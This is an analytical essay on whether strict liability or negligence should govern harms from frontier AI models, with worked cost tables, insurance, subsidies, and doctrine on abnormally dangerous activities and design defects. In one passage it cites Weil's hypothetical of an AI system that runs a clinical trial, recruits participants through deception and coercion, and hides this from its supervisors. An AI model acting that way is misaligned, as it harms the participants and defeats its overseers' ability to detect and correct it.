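When the standard is uncertain, a firm gains too little from reducing harm, because it expects to escape paying for some of that harm anyway. This encourages too little care. The firm also gains from lowering its chance of being found in breach, but society does not, since a finding of no breach only moves the loss to the victim. That encourages too much care. Which effect is stronger depends on how the chance of a breach finding changes with spending on precautions.

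Two kinds of court might hear the case against the developer. A vague court finds a breach half the time if the developer spent $10 million, 30% of the time if it spent $30 million and 25% of the time if it spent $35 million. A harsh court nearly always finds a breach unless the developer spent $35 million. The table below shows the developer's expected cost in millions of dollars, with the chance of a breach finding in brackets and the cheapest choice under each rule in bold.

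| Safety spending | Strict liability | Negligence, known standard of 30 | Negligence, vague court | Negligence, harsh court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 (100%) | 100 (100%) |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | **30** (50%) | 50 (100%) |
| 30 | **46** | **30** | 34.8 (30%) | 44.4 (90%) |
| 35 | 50 | 35 | 38.75 (25%) | **38** (20%) |

The developer that faces the vague court spends $10 million. Spending another $20 million would prevent $24 million of expected harm but would cut its expected damages by only $15.2 million. The developer that faces the harsh court spends $35 million. The last $5 million prevents only $1 million of expected harm, but it cuts expected damages by $11.4 million because a breach finding becomes much less likely. Under strict liability the developer spends $30 million, which is the best amount, and no court has to work that amount out.

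There is a simple formula for the direction of the mistake. Calfee and Craswell write theirs in terms of the risk a firm creates, but it is easier to apply here in terms of spending. Let q be the chance that a court finds a breach after an accident. At the best level of care, one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A firm at that level will want to spend less if

1 − q > (fall in q per extra dollar) × p × h

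and more if the inequality runs the other way. In the vague court, the left side is 0.7 at $30 million. The right side is about 0.16, because q falls by one percentage point per million dollars and the expected harm is $16 million. In the harsh court, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is about 2.2.

Errors can distort care even if courts are right on average. Calfee and Craswell show this for courts that are equally likely to set the standard too high or too low. If a court's errors follow a bell curve, their formula implies that firms take too much care when the standard deviation is less than about 80% of the best level of risk, and too little when it is more. In the example, the best level of risk is 0.8%, so the dividing line is about 0.64 percentage points. Juries that hear experts whose estimates differ a hundredfold could easily vary by more than that, which suggests that frontier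 developers would take too little care. This is only a rough guide, because a permitted risk can't fall below zero, which rules out a very wide bell curve. Hindsight bias would also push juries towards too strict a standard, and firms whose managers dislike risk lean further towards too much care.

The effect of an unclear standard also depends on the rules on causation. Suppose the harsh court decides that a developer that spent $30 million should have spent $35 million. The missing precaution would have prevented only one accident in sixteen, so a victim who has to prove that it probably would have prevented hers should lose. The developer then has little reason to spend the extra $5 million. Calfee and Craswell find that if firms pay only for the additional harm their breach causes, uncertainty can still lead to too little care but never to too much. So the more strictly courts apply the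 causation requirement, the more likely an unclear standard is to make developers take too little care.

The vague court could correct for its own vagueness by changing the damages. If it multiplied every award by 1.5, the developer's total cost would be $40 million if it spent $10 million on precautions and $37.2 million if it spent $30 million, so it would choose the better level. But no single multiplier works in the harsh court, because reducing awards enough to make spending $30 million cheaper overall than spending $35 million would make spending $10 million cheaper still. To correct the awards, a judge would have to know how juries were going wrong, and a judge who knew that could probably give them a better standard.

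In this example, uncertainty costs society relatively little. Either mistake raises the total cost from $46 million to $50 million, whereas a developer that faced no liability would spend nothing on precautions and leave an expected cost of $100 million. Other numbers would make the $4 million gap larger, but even a vague threat of liability can lower the total cost considerably.

The economist Mario Rizzo took a more radical view in his 1980 article "Law Amid Flux." According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, he thought that technological change and other uncertainties made efficiency an impossible goal for tort law, and that strict liability was preferable for that reason. This argument does not require showing that strict liability produces the best level of care. But if efficiency is impossible, it can't justify making developers pay instead of victims, so someone who accepts Rizzo's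 premise needs a different reason, such as a moral principle about who should bear the losses.

### Hidden precautions and the decision to release

The table represents safety as a single sum that a court can look up. Much of what keeps a model safe is harder to observe, such as how attentively employees read test transcripts. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under strict liability, the firm might replace the crane because it would have to pay for any accident. Under negligence, it might not, because a victim would struggle to prove that the firm clearly needed a newer one. Strict liability gives firms a reason to take every worthwhile precaution, including those that a victim could not prove the firm should have taken.

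The same logic applies to precautions that nobody has invented yet. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that this matters especially for frontier AI, because no one knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. After spending $30 million on precautions under strict liability, the developer in the example still expects to pay $16 million for harm. A new technique that halved the remaining risk would save it $8 million per release, so it has a reason to fund the research. Under negligence, if the developer already met a known standard of care, the technique would save it nothing in damages.

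As in the earlier case of a $200 million harm, strict liability also makes the developer consider whether to release the model, whereas an uncertain negligence standard does so only if courts treat the release itself as careless. Under the uncertain standard, the developer pays an expected $30 million for a release that costs society $50 million, so it takes too little care and has too much reason to release.

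How much of a product a company sells depends partly on its price. Shavell shows that under strict liability the price includes the expected harm, so people buy less of a dangerous product. Under negligence the price leaves out the risk that remains despite reasonable care, so people buy too much if the victims are strangers. If the victims are the customers, those who are well informed already consider the danger when deciding how much to buy. Those who underestimate it buy too much under negligence, and strict liability corrects this by raising the price. Many chatbot users probably underestimate the danger, but a higher price can't discourage anyone from using a free product. The company might instead limit free use or exclude the riskiest users.

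No liability rule leads both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity. Whoever does not bear the losses that remain after reasonable care has too little reason to limit their activity. Under strict liability, for instance, a hospital that expects full compensation for a cyberattack has less reason to limit how much of its work depends on vulnerable computers. Shavell concludes that strict liability is better when controlling the injurer's activity is more important than controlling the victim's. That seems likely to be the case when the victims have never used the model and can do little to avoid the harm.

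American courts generally apply strict liability only to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Frontier AI might stop qualifying once many companies build it or most people use it. Shavell thinks the requirement that an activity be uncommon is a mistake, since a dangerous activity does more harm when more people engage in it. On his view, the spread of powerful models would strengthen the case for strict liability. He found no other country that has the requirement, and he traces it to the advisers who drafted the first restatement of American tort law in the 1930s.

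### When the developer cannot pay

So far the developer has been able to pay the whole $2 billion. Suppose instead that it has $1.2 billion left after paying for safety. It can't lose more than that in any disaster, so its expected costs, again in millions of dollars, become:

| Safety spending | Strict liability | Negligence, known standard of 30 | Negligence, vague court | Negligence, harsh court |
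| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | **34** | 34 | **22** | **34** |
| 30 | 39.6 | **30** | 32.9 | 38.6 |
| 35 | 44 | 35 | 37.3 | 36.8 |

Under strict liability, the developer now spends $10 million on precautions. Spending another $20 million would reduce its expected damages by only $14.4 million, since the victims would bear the rest of the loss. The developer still spends $30 million under the known negligence standard, because compliance removes its liability.

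Ramakrishnan uses this result to argue against strict liability for the largest AI risks. He imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company took reasonable care, and the company would then survive. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can use this prospect to argue for better testing and safeguards. If the company will be liable whatever it does, they lose that argument, and executives and programmers who may care less about risk have more influence.

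The table shows that negligence keeps its advantage only when the developer knows what standard to meet. With the vague court, the developer spends $10 million, just as it does under strict liability. It now spends only $10 million with the harsh court too, since $35 million is too much to spend for a good chance of saving $1.2 billion. Insolvency is therefore a strong objection to strict liability where reasonable care is easy to define, but a much weaker one where it isn't. Someone who thinks courts can't define reasonable care for frontier AI has little reason to expect negligence to do better than strict liability with developers that can't pay.

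Negligence with a known standard also fails if the developer has too few assets. In the example, it leads the developer to spend the best amount on precautions, $30 million, only when the developer has more than $1 billion. Strict liability does so only when the developer has more than about $1.67 billion, so negligence is better between those figures. Below $1 billion, neither rule works, because the developer would rather risk losing everything than spend $30 million on precautions.

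Ramakrishnan's own numerical example has this problem. A developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of harm. The chance is 2% if it does nothing, 1% if it spends $10 million on safety, 0.5% if it spends $50 million and 0.1% if it spends $200 million. He writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose one of the two more expensive programmes, depending on how closely the court's view of reasonable care follows the reductions in risk. A court that applied the Hand formula would require the $200 million programme, since the last $150 million prevents $800 million of expected harm. But a developer that spends nothing expects to lose only $100 million, 2% of its assets, so a purely self-interested one would not spend $200 million to avoid that loss. It would spend $10 million and accept an expected loss of $50 million, as it would under strict liability.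 In this example, negligence reduces risk more than strict liability only if the court accepts the $50 million programme as reasonable care.

Real managers may well spend more than this because they care about their employees, their reputations or other people's lives, but they would have those motives under either rule.

### Insurance and near misses

To address insolvency, Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it found affordable insurance or raised enough money from investors to insure itself. Weil calls this a hybrid of liability and regulation.

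In the example, suppose the law requires insurance for the full $2 billion and the premium equals the expected harm. The developer would pay a premium of $40 million if it spent $10 million on safety, and $16 million if it spent $30 million. Its costs would be the same as in the first table, so it would spend $30 million on safety even if it had almost no assets.

Liability insurance preserves a developer's incentive to take care only if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. If the premium were the same whatever the developer did, the developer would save nothing by spending on safety and so would spend nothing, which is worse than having no insurance. Shavell notes that when insurers can't observe care, firms generally buy only partial cover, and the risk they keep gives them some reason to be careful. A law that required full cover would remove that reason. Insurers would therefore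 have to inspect developers closely, as they once inspected steam boilers, and decide which precautions deserve a lower premium.

Insurers would also need an estimate of the risk. In the earlier example of a $10 billion disaster, a 0.01% chance implies a premium of $1 million and a 5% chance implies one of $500 million, before the insurer adds anything for its own costs and uncertainty. Experts would still disagree about the risk, but an underwriter would have to resolve the disagreement instead of a jury. Unlike a jury, an underwriter sets the price before any accident, so hindsight can't distort its judgment, and it loses money if it guesses too low. It can also refuse to provide coverage. Ramakrishnan thinks misuse of general-purpose models is hard to insure against because nobody can foresee all the ways people might misuse them. If insurers agree, a requirement to insure would work much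 like a ban. Weil seems willing to accept this for models whose developers can't convince anyone that the models are safe.

For disasters too large for any insurer to cover, Weil relies on the punitive damages for near misses described in an earlier section. He gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial, recruits 100 people through deception and coercion, and hides this from its supervisors. Each participant suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. If a jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would add $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant.

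Weil admits that current law is an obstacle. Courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards that are a high multiple of the compensation, and in this case the multiple is 200. The approach also fails if no smaller accidents happen first. And it gives the jury a harder job than negligence does. A jury can find a breach by deciding only that the risk was above some threshold, but to calculate these damages it has to put a number on the risk, and the award rises or falls in proportion. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that a jury that has seen how a system failed is better placed to make one than a regulator beforehand. The comparison with regulation is fair, but strict liability still requires courts to estimate risk unless the developer or its insurer can pay for the worst case.

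### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

Strict liability can stop a worthwhile release when most of the benefits go to people who do not pay the developer. Suppose a medical chatbot prevents 100 deaths a year through correct advice and causes 10 through advice that is reasonable but wrong. If courts award $5 million for each death, strict liability costs the developer $50 million a year. If the service earns only $40 million a year, the developer will shut it down, and a net 90 more people will die each year. Under negligence, the developer would keep the service running, provided juries recognized that the wrong advice was reasonable.

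One traditional reply, which an English judge gave in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), a case about a dangerous machine, is that an activity should stop if it can't pay for the damage it does. That is a good answer when the owner receives nearly all the benefits, but Ramakrishnan thinks it is a poor one for general-purpose AI, whose benefits, like the internet's, spread widely. He suggests that exposure to lawsuits has probably led manufacturers to withdraw or underproduce vaccines, despite their great value to society.

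Shavell, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, argues more carefully that the right response in principle is to combine strict liability with subsidies. A subsidy equal to the outside benefits would keep the chatbot running, while strict liability would still make its developer look for ways to prevent the 10 deaths. Weil proposes the same for AI and describes freeing developers from liability for some of the harm they cause as a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy."

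In the first example, a developer that meets a known negligence standard avoids paying for $16 million of expected harm that it would have to cover under strict liability. This saving is in effect a subsidy, and its size doesn't depend on how useful the model is. If two equally careful developers release models with different residual risks, the one with the more dangerous model gets the larger subsidy.

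Ramakrishnan objects that nobody could target the subsidies finely enough. Suppose that answering one type of coding request earns the developer one cent, is worth a dollar more than that to the average user and creates five cents of expected harm to strangers. The model should answer, but under strict liability the developer loses four cents on average each time and has a reason to make it refuse. A grant for releasing the model, whatever its size, would not remove that reason. Only a payment for answering that type of request would, and no government agency could set millions of such payments sensibly. Ramakrishnan also considers having the government reimburse developers who lose lawsuits, but this would amount to a public compensation scheme, and he sees little point in making victims sue first if the government is going to compensate them.

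He is probably right that the subsidies could not be precise enough, though the distortion may be smaller than the example suggests. A model that refuses too many harmless requests loses customers to one that doesn't, so the developer earns more from answering than the one cent in the example. A developer can also find out more about who is asking, or monitor for misuse, instead of refusing everyone. Weil similarly says that liability mostly pushes developers towards such measures if they can reduce risk without giving up much of the benefit.

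Negligence also causes some unnecessary refusals. Ramakrishnan concedes that the cost of lawsuits and the chance of a mistaken verdict would make developers too cautious even when an answer is justified. He proposes dismissing weak claims early, but courts would then have to recognize a justified answer, which is another judgment about reasonable care. That judgment may be easy for questions about medicine doses but hard for a model that helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws.

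Ramakrishnan's objection applies in full when a judge adopts strict liability, because a judge can't create subsidies to go with it. A legislature could at least subsidize the most obviously beneficial uses, such as medical research, when it changes the liability rule.

### Testing and keeping records

Both rules affect how much a developer tries to find out about its own model. Suppose a new test costs $500,000 and other companies do not use it yet. It has a 10% chance of revealing a flaw with $10 million of expected harm, which the developer could fix for $2 million. Under strict liability, the developer runs the test because, on average, skipping it costs $1 million in damages, while running it and fixing any flaw costs $700,000.

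Under negligence, a court that goes by custom would not blame the developer for skipping the test. If the developer runs the test and finds the flaw, it must fix the flaw or risk a court finding that it ignored a known danger. The test would therefore cost the developer $700,000 and save it nothing. The Hand formula would require the test, since its expected benefit exceeds its cost, but the developer can't be sure that a jury would see this.

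Strict liability gives developers a better reason to learn about dangers privately. Ramakrishnan doubts that it would fully overcome their reluctance to do so, because evidence that a company knew of a risk can still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish those awards, but he thinks this would have a serious drawback, since ordinary compensation can be too low to make companies careful.

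Ramakrishnan's more serious objection is that strict liability makes evidence of causation more dangerous to the developer. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can keep logs showing who used the model for an attack. If it releases the weights for anyone to download, victims will often be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Open release may be the riskier choice, yet it protects the developer from lawsuits. Under negligence, a jury might decide that choosing open release without a good reason was itself careless, which discourages the developer from doing so. Ramakrishnan sees no such deterrent under strict liability.

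Strict liability could give a developer a strong reason to hide its model's role in harm. In the first example, a developer that spends $30 million on safety expects to pay another $16 million in damages. If victims could trace only half of the harm to its model without records, it would save $8 million by keeping none. It would then also cut its safety spending to $10 million, because its total expected cost would be $30 million, compared with $38 million if it kept spending $30 million on safety. A developer that met a known negligence standard would owe nothing with or without records, so it would not have this reason to hide its model's role. A legislature that adopted strict liability might therefore need to require logs, or let courts presume causation against a developer that chose not to keep them. Neither measure would work well for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

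Strict liability would give plaintiffs less reason to investigate a developer's conduct, unless they want punitive damages. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira treat this as a reason to prefer negligence in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), which Ramakrishnan cites. The documents that plaintiffs uncover can damage a company's reputation, and Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of several empirical studies according to which this damage deters companies more than the money they lose in court. If so, a comparison of expected damages, like the tables above, leaves out part of negligence's deterrent effect.

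### The size of the harm

Under strict liability, the developer has to work out the best level of care, but the court does not. The developer will get it right only if it expects to pay the right amount in damages, so the most important thing for a court to get right is the size of the harm.

Suppose the developer can pay in full but expects courts to award only $1.2 billion for the $2 billion of harm. Its costs are then the same as if it had only $1.2 billion, so it spends $10 million under strict liability. Awards could easily fall short in this way, because courts often refuse compensation for purely economic losses and people with small losses seldom sue. The result is the same if awards are accurate but the developer underestimates every chance of harm by 40%.

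A known negligence standard is less sensitive to these errors. The developer in the example would still spend $30 million if it expected to pay for only 60% of the harm, whether because of low awards or its own optimism. It would also spend $30 million if awards were far too high, since it would not expect to pay them. Under strict liability, excessive awards would also leave its safety spending unchanged until they exceeded $10 billion, but awards well below that could stop a worthwhile release. An award of $6 billion, for example, would raise the developer's cost of release from $46 million to $78 million.

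Strict liability is therefore vulnerable to mistakes about damages, and negligence to mistakes about the standard of care. For most injuries, courts are better at assessing damages than at setting the standard of care. They have long experience of valuing lost wages, medical bills and damaged property, and they can examine these losses after the event. They can't observe the probability of a rare accident, even after one has happened. It is less clear that courts could sensibly value the harm from a disaster with millions of victims. Weil also accepts that tort law can't deal with some harms at all, such as political disinformation or the danger that one developer creates by pushing its rivals to move faster.

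Lower legal costs are a weaker reason to prefer strict liability than they may seem. Each case should be cheaper and easier to settle because nobody has to argue about reasonable care. But more people would sue, because victims of a careful developer would also have a claim. Shavell sees no clear reason to expect either rule to be cheaper overall. He cites estimates that administering the liability system already costs at least a dollar for every dollar that victims receive.

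## Judgments about care that remain under strict liability

If developers were strictly liable for every harm to which their models contributed, courts would never have to consider reasonable care, but few people want a rule that broad. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and empty it. Under the broad rule, the developer would have to pay because the lessons helped cause the theft. In another of his examples, a university carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He doubts that any court would hold the original developer liable unless the developer had reason to suspect that the university would be careless. To apply that exception, a court would have to judge the developer's care.

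Strict liability needs limits, and it is usually applied only to abnormally dangerous activities or defective products. A Rhode Island bill would have used a newer limit, applying it only when an AI system did something that would be wrongful if a human did it. Each of these limits brings back some questions about care, although a few of those questions are easier than the ones in a negligence trial.

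### The tests for an abnormally dangerous activity

American courts mostly rely on two tests from the American Law Institute's restatements of tort law. Under section 520 of the Second Restatement, a judge weighs six factors:

- whether the activity creates a high risk of harm to people, land or belongings
- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
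- whether the place is inappropriate for it
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Section 20 of the Third Restatement requires only that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage.

Under either test, the judge has to consider how much risk remains after reasonable care. Under a comment to section 520, the risk need only remain after the defendant has taken all reasonable precautions; it need not be one that "no conceivable precautions or care could eliminate." To estimate the remaining risk, the judge needs some idea of which precautions are reasonable and how well they work.

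Neither test lists uncertainty about what care requires as a reason for strict liability. A plaintiff who proves that experts cannot agree on how a careful developer would behave has not yet shown that a large risk remains even when developers are careful. The more convincingly she argues that nobody can identify reasonable care, the harder it is to say what risk would remain once a developer had taken it.

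### *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid*

In January 1979, a rail tank car carrying 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic chemical, started leaking in a yard just south of Chicago. The authorities evacuated about 3,000 people. The Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, which ran the yard, spent nearly $1 million on a state-ordered clean-up. It sued American Cyanamid, which had made and shipped the chemical, and the trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable.

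A federal appeals court reversed that decision in 1990. Judge Richard Posner thought the analysis should start with whether reasonable care can prevent the accident. Negligence is the ordinary rule, he wrote, and when people can avoid an activity's hazards by being careful, "there is no need to switch to strict liability." The chemical had escaped because the lid on an outlet broke after somebody failed to maintain or inspect it properly, not because it had eaten through the tank. Negligence therefore stayed the rule, even though the cargo was very dangerous. Posner also considered whether strict liability might lead shippers to send such chemicals around cities, but doubted this was practical because the railway lines met in the cities.

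He contrasted the leak with *Guille v. Swan* (1822), in which a balloonist landed in a vegetable garden in New York City and a crowd trampled the vegetables. Nobody could steer a balloon well at the time, so greater care would not have helped much.

A plaintiff seeking strict liability against a frontier developer would want to persuade the judge that reasonable care could not have made the model safe, but most of her evidence may suggest that it could have. Plaintiffs in the early chatbot suits allege that OpenAI rushed its tests and left out available safeguards. The better they prove this, the easier it is for the company to answer that negligence is the right rule. A plaintiff may argue strict liability and negligence in the alternative, but evidence that helps one claim will often hurt the other.

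Posner's opinion leaves room for the argument from uncertainty. He wrote that the threat of a negligence suit adequately deters careless accidents when victims can prove the carelessness in court. If victims of AI accidents usually can't, his reason for keeping negligence is weaker. But everyone in his case knew what a sound outlet lid looked like. The difficulty was finding out who had neglected it, so the case did not involve uncertainty about what a careful company would have done. His court was also applying Illinois law, which courts in other states do not have to follow.

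### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson applies the six factors to a program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted patients' future costs instead of their medical needs. Because Black patients had historically spent less on health care, it ranked them below white patients who were no sicker. Henson concludes that the program arguably meets three of the six, including the inability to eliminate the risk through reasonable care.

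Henson's evidence on that factor seems to support the opposite conclusion. After researchers told the manufacturer about the bias, the two worked together to change what the program predicted, which reduced the bias by 84%. Henson treats the remaining 16% as unavoidable. But a negligence court could demand precautions like these, a check that reveals a serious bias and a simple change that removes most of it. Henson suggests that the better question may be whether the manufacturer can use reasonable care to eliminate the risks it now knows about. A judge would have to consider much the same evidence to answer that question as in a negligence case.

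Henson also makes a mistake in estimating the harm. Without the bias, the share of Black patients among those the program selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. She infers from the difference that 28.8% of the study's Black patients, or 1,750 people, missed out on extra care. But the percentages describe the make-up of the selected group, so they do not show how many people missed out.

Henson proposes a revised test for AI that drops the common usage and location factors and adds "the inability to foresee harms," even when the defendant takes reasonable care. This would come closer than existing law to treating ignorance as a reason for strict liability. It appears to conflict with the Third Restatement, which requires a foreseeable risk, though the two might be compatible if a developer can foresee that a model may do serious harm but not how. A judge applying Henson's new factor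 would still need to determine which harms a careful developer could have foreseen.

Weil applies the Third Restatement to frontier models. He thinks training and deploying them is clearly not in common usage, because it takes so much computing power. The key issue for him is whether they pose a highly significant risk of harm despite reasonable care, which is also the question that strict liability was supposed to let courts avoid. He thinks the evidence suggests that the models do pose such a risk, at least for catastrophic misuse and misalignment, but he expects the question to be controversial.

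Critics of the comparison with blasting point out that people had seen what explosives could do before courts imposed strict liability, and that experts and the public agreed about the danger. Frontier AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, and experts disagree about how likely one is. The technology's benefits also extend well beyond the companies that build it. One critic adds that even Weil accepts that advanced AI is "super unlikely" to fit the legal definition.

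Weil replied that this misrepresents him. He had written that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation" and would not be the likely result of applying existing doctrine mechanically. But he thinks courts should do it if they become convinced that advanced AI poses a significant risk of human extinction, because doing so would fit the reasons for having the category. He and his critics therefore make similar predictions about what courts will do and disagree mainly about whether courts should change the law.

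The critics' point about experience is serious. If judges wait until the danger is obvious to everyone, they will probably impose strict liability only after the first disaster. Acting sooner would require them to rely on the contested estimates that make negligence difficult to apply.

In an essay for Tech Policy Press, Duke law professor Keith Porcaro writes that judges and juries in a negligence case might have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care is. He argues for an ultrahazardous regime, which he says "dispenses with all of that," because advanced AI creates "some degree of risk" to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. But almost every activity carries some risk that can't be removed, and a judge would need to understand at least some of the research to decide whether the risk from AI is large enough to count as ultrahazardous.

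Porcaro calls the Hugging Face intrusion a perfect example, because OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible. Those facts suggest carelessness, which on Posner's reasoning is an argument for a negligence rule. Porcaro also concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical harm, not to financial loss and data theft, although he thinks they could stretch it.

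These writers also disagree about which activity is dangerous. Henson means doctors' use of a program, Weil means the training and deployment of a model, and Porcaro means the testing or use of a model. Porcaro would make both the hosting company and the user liable. The choice matters because courts have generally refused to impose this kind of liability on those who sell or distribute dangerous things. A comment to the Third Restatement explains that the danger of guns comes from their improper use, not their sale. On that view, a developer that released a model's weights might escape strict liability while the person who ran the model faced it.

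The common usage requirement could soon become an obstacle to strict liability. Ramakrishnan quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that open-source Chinese models would match the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. Weil's point that few companies train frontier models might still hold then, but a judge could decide that the relevant activity is offering a model that can hack, which many companies would be doing.

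### Separating dangerous capabilities from ordinary ones

A narrower form of strict liability would cover only harm from a model's abnormally dangerous capabilities. It would cover designing new pathogens but not sending email efficiently, even though that helps people who spread malware. Ramakrishnan is more concerned about the cases in between. A judge might decide that a model's ability to attack critical infrastructure on its own, which could kill thousands of people, is abnormally dangerous. The judge might then have to decide whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code is also abnormally dangerous, and then whether the ability to find flaws in simple code is.

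Ramakrishnan sees no deep difference in kind between these abilities. They differ in how much harm to expect from releasing a model that has them, and therefore in how much caution and justification the release requires. He argues that these are negligence judgments.

Henderson's warning about indeterminate boundaries, from his 2002 article *Why Negligence Dominates Tort*, broadens the objection. It applies even to a strict liability system that avoids relying on ideas of fault, and a system that does rely on them is self-defeating.

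A legislature could avoid this dilemma by applying strict liability to every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. This threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, since a large model can be harmless and a small one dangerous, but it would be precise, and courts could apply it without considering how careful anyone was. Judges would find it hard to justify inventing such a number themselves. They could borrow the thresholds that developers have set for dangerous capabilities, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level, but a developer would then have a reason to put its models in a lower category.

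Ramakrishnan may also exaggerate how similar the two inquiries are. In Hand formula terms, a judge who classifies a capability needs to know roughly how large P × L is after reasonable care. A jury deciding on breach also needs to know the burden of a particular precaution and how much it would have reduced P. The inquiries overlap more under the Second Restatement, because the judge also weighs the activity's value to the community, which is not part of the Third Restatement's test.

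### One ruling or many verdicts

Defenders of strict liability can reply that classifying an activity once is easier than deciding whether a developer should have taken each of many precautions. A judge classifies the activity as a matter of law, so later courts in the same state can follow the ruling, which they cannot do with a jury's verdict about a test the developer did not run.

This reply works well when experts disagree about precautions. In the earlier example of a model that might do $2 billion of harm, safety budgets of $10 million, $30 million and $35 million all left a chance of harm of at least 0.75%. Suppose a judge regards any chance above 0.5% as highly significant. Experts may disagree about which budget is reasonable, and in a negligence trial that question could decide the verdict. This judge doesn't have to answer it, because the remaining risk is above 0.5% with any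 of the three budgets.

The reply works much less well when experts disagree about the size of the risk. In the example of the $50 million delay, one expert put the initial chance of a disaster at 0.01% and another at 5%. If reasonable care halves the risk, the remaining chance is 0.005% on the first estimate and 2.5% on the second. The judge has to decide which expert is closer to the truth before classifying the activity. This leaves the judge with the harder dispute, since experts seem to agree more about precautions than about the chance of a catastrophe.

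If a state's highest court wrongly classifies all frontier development as abnormally dangerous, every developer faces strict liability in that state until the court or the legislature changes the rule, whereas a jury that wrongly finds one release careless makes only one developer pay. Courts in different states could also reach different conclusions. If the question first comes up after a disaster, hindsight could affect a judge's estimate of the remaining risk much as it affects a jury's.

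How much work the ruling saves depends on its breadth. A court that classified the training of all frontier models as abnormally dangerous would rarely have to revisit the classification, but its rule would also cover coding tutors and email assistants. If it classified only certain capabilities, it would have to reconsider whenever a new model had slightly different ones. Abraham and Sharkey's approach, in which the rule varies with the use of AI and the type of harm, would require courts to draw still more distinctions. For them, the critical question is whether tort law can use such different approaches to what looks like one subject.

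### Design defects

Design claims in products liability resemble negligence claims, even though products liability is often called strict, because courts mostly compare risks with benefits or ask for a reasonable alternative design. A plaintiff could argue that a model with the $5 million filter from the earlier example, which removed 40% of the risk, was the better design. The filter would be worth its cost if the initial chance of harm were at least 0.125%, the same threshold as in a negligence case, and the jury would hear the same experts.

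The jury judges the product instead of the company's conduct, so the plaintiff does not have to prove who at the company should have thought of the filter. That saves her some investigation, but she still has to show that the filter was worth adding.

Some states also use a consumer expectations test, under which a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Ramakrishnan describes this as arguably the only truly strict form of liability for design. A chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself would probably fail the test even if the plaintiff offered no evidence about alternative designs. But Ramakrishnan also cites Henderson and Twerski's observation that most cases supporting the test involve obvious failures from which a jury could infer negligence anyway.

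The consumer expectations test is least useful for complicated technology. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a woman claimed that a defect in her Camaro had made her ankle injuries worse in a collision. The California Supreme Court held that jurors should use the test only when they know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. In more technical cases, they have to weigh risks and benefits. Few people have settled expectations about how often an AI agent should refuse to write code that could help an attacker, so a California jury would probably have to weigh risks and benefits instead.

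The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, has a similar structure. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage and the loss of data not used professionally. It does not matter whether the manufacturer was careless, but the victim must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and the effect of any ability it has to keep learning.

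The directive deals with the difficulty of proof mainly through presumptions that the manufacturer can rebut. A court presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use, or if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. This approach resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine more than strict liability for blasting.

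Manufacturers generally have a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although EU member states can restrict it. This standard is more demanding than reasonable care, because the defence fails if the necessary knowledge was accessible anywhere, even if a reasonable company would not have found it. Still, a European court hearing a case about a frontier model's unexpected behaviour would have to decide what the field could have discovered before the release. American courts would face much the same question when deciding whether a developer had been careless.

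### Punitive damages

A strictly liable developer may also face punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. A plaintiff can recover ordinary compensation without proving fault, but must prove something worse than negligence to get punitive damages. In *Benavides*, the design claim was brought in strict products liability, but most of the award was punitive and so depended on how the jury viewed Tesla's conduct.

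Many states allow punitive damages for recklessness. Under the Third Restatement, a person is reckless if they know of a risk, or know facts that make it obvious, and fail to take a precaution whose burden is so slight compared with the risk that the failure shows indifference. This test is close to the Hand formula, except that the risk must exceed the burden by a large margin. If the chance of the $10 billion disaster was 5%, the $5 million filter would have prevented $200 million of expected harm, forty times its cost, and leaving it out could well look like indifference. If the chance was 0.01%, the filter would have prevented only $400,000 of expected harm, so leaving it out was not even negligent.

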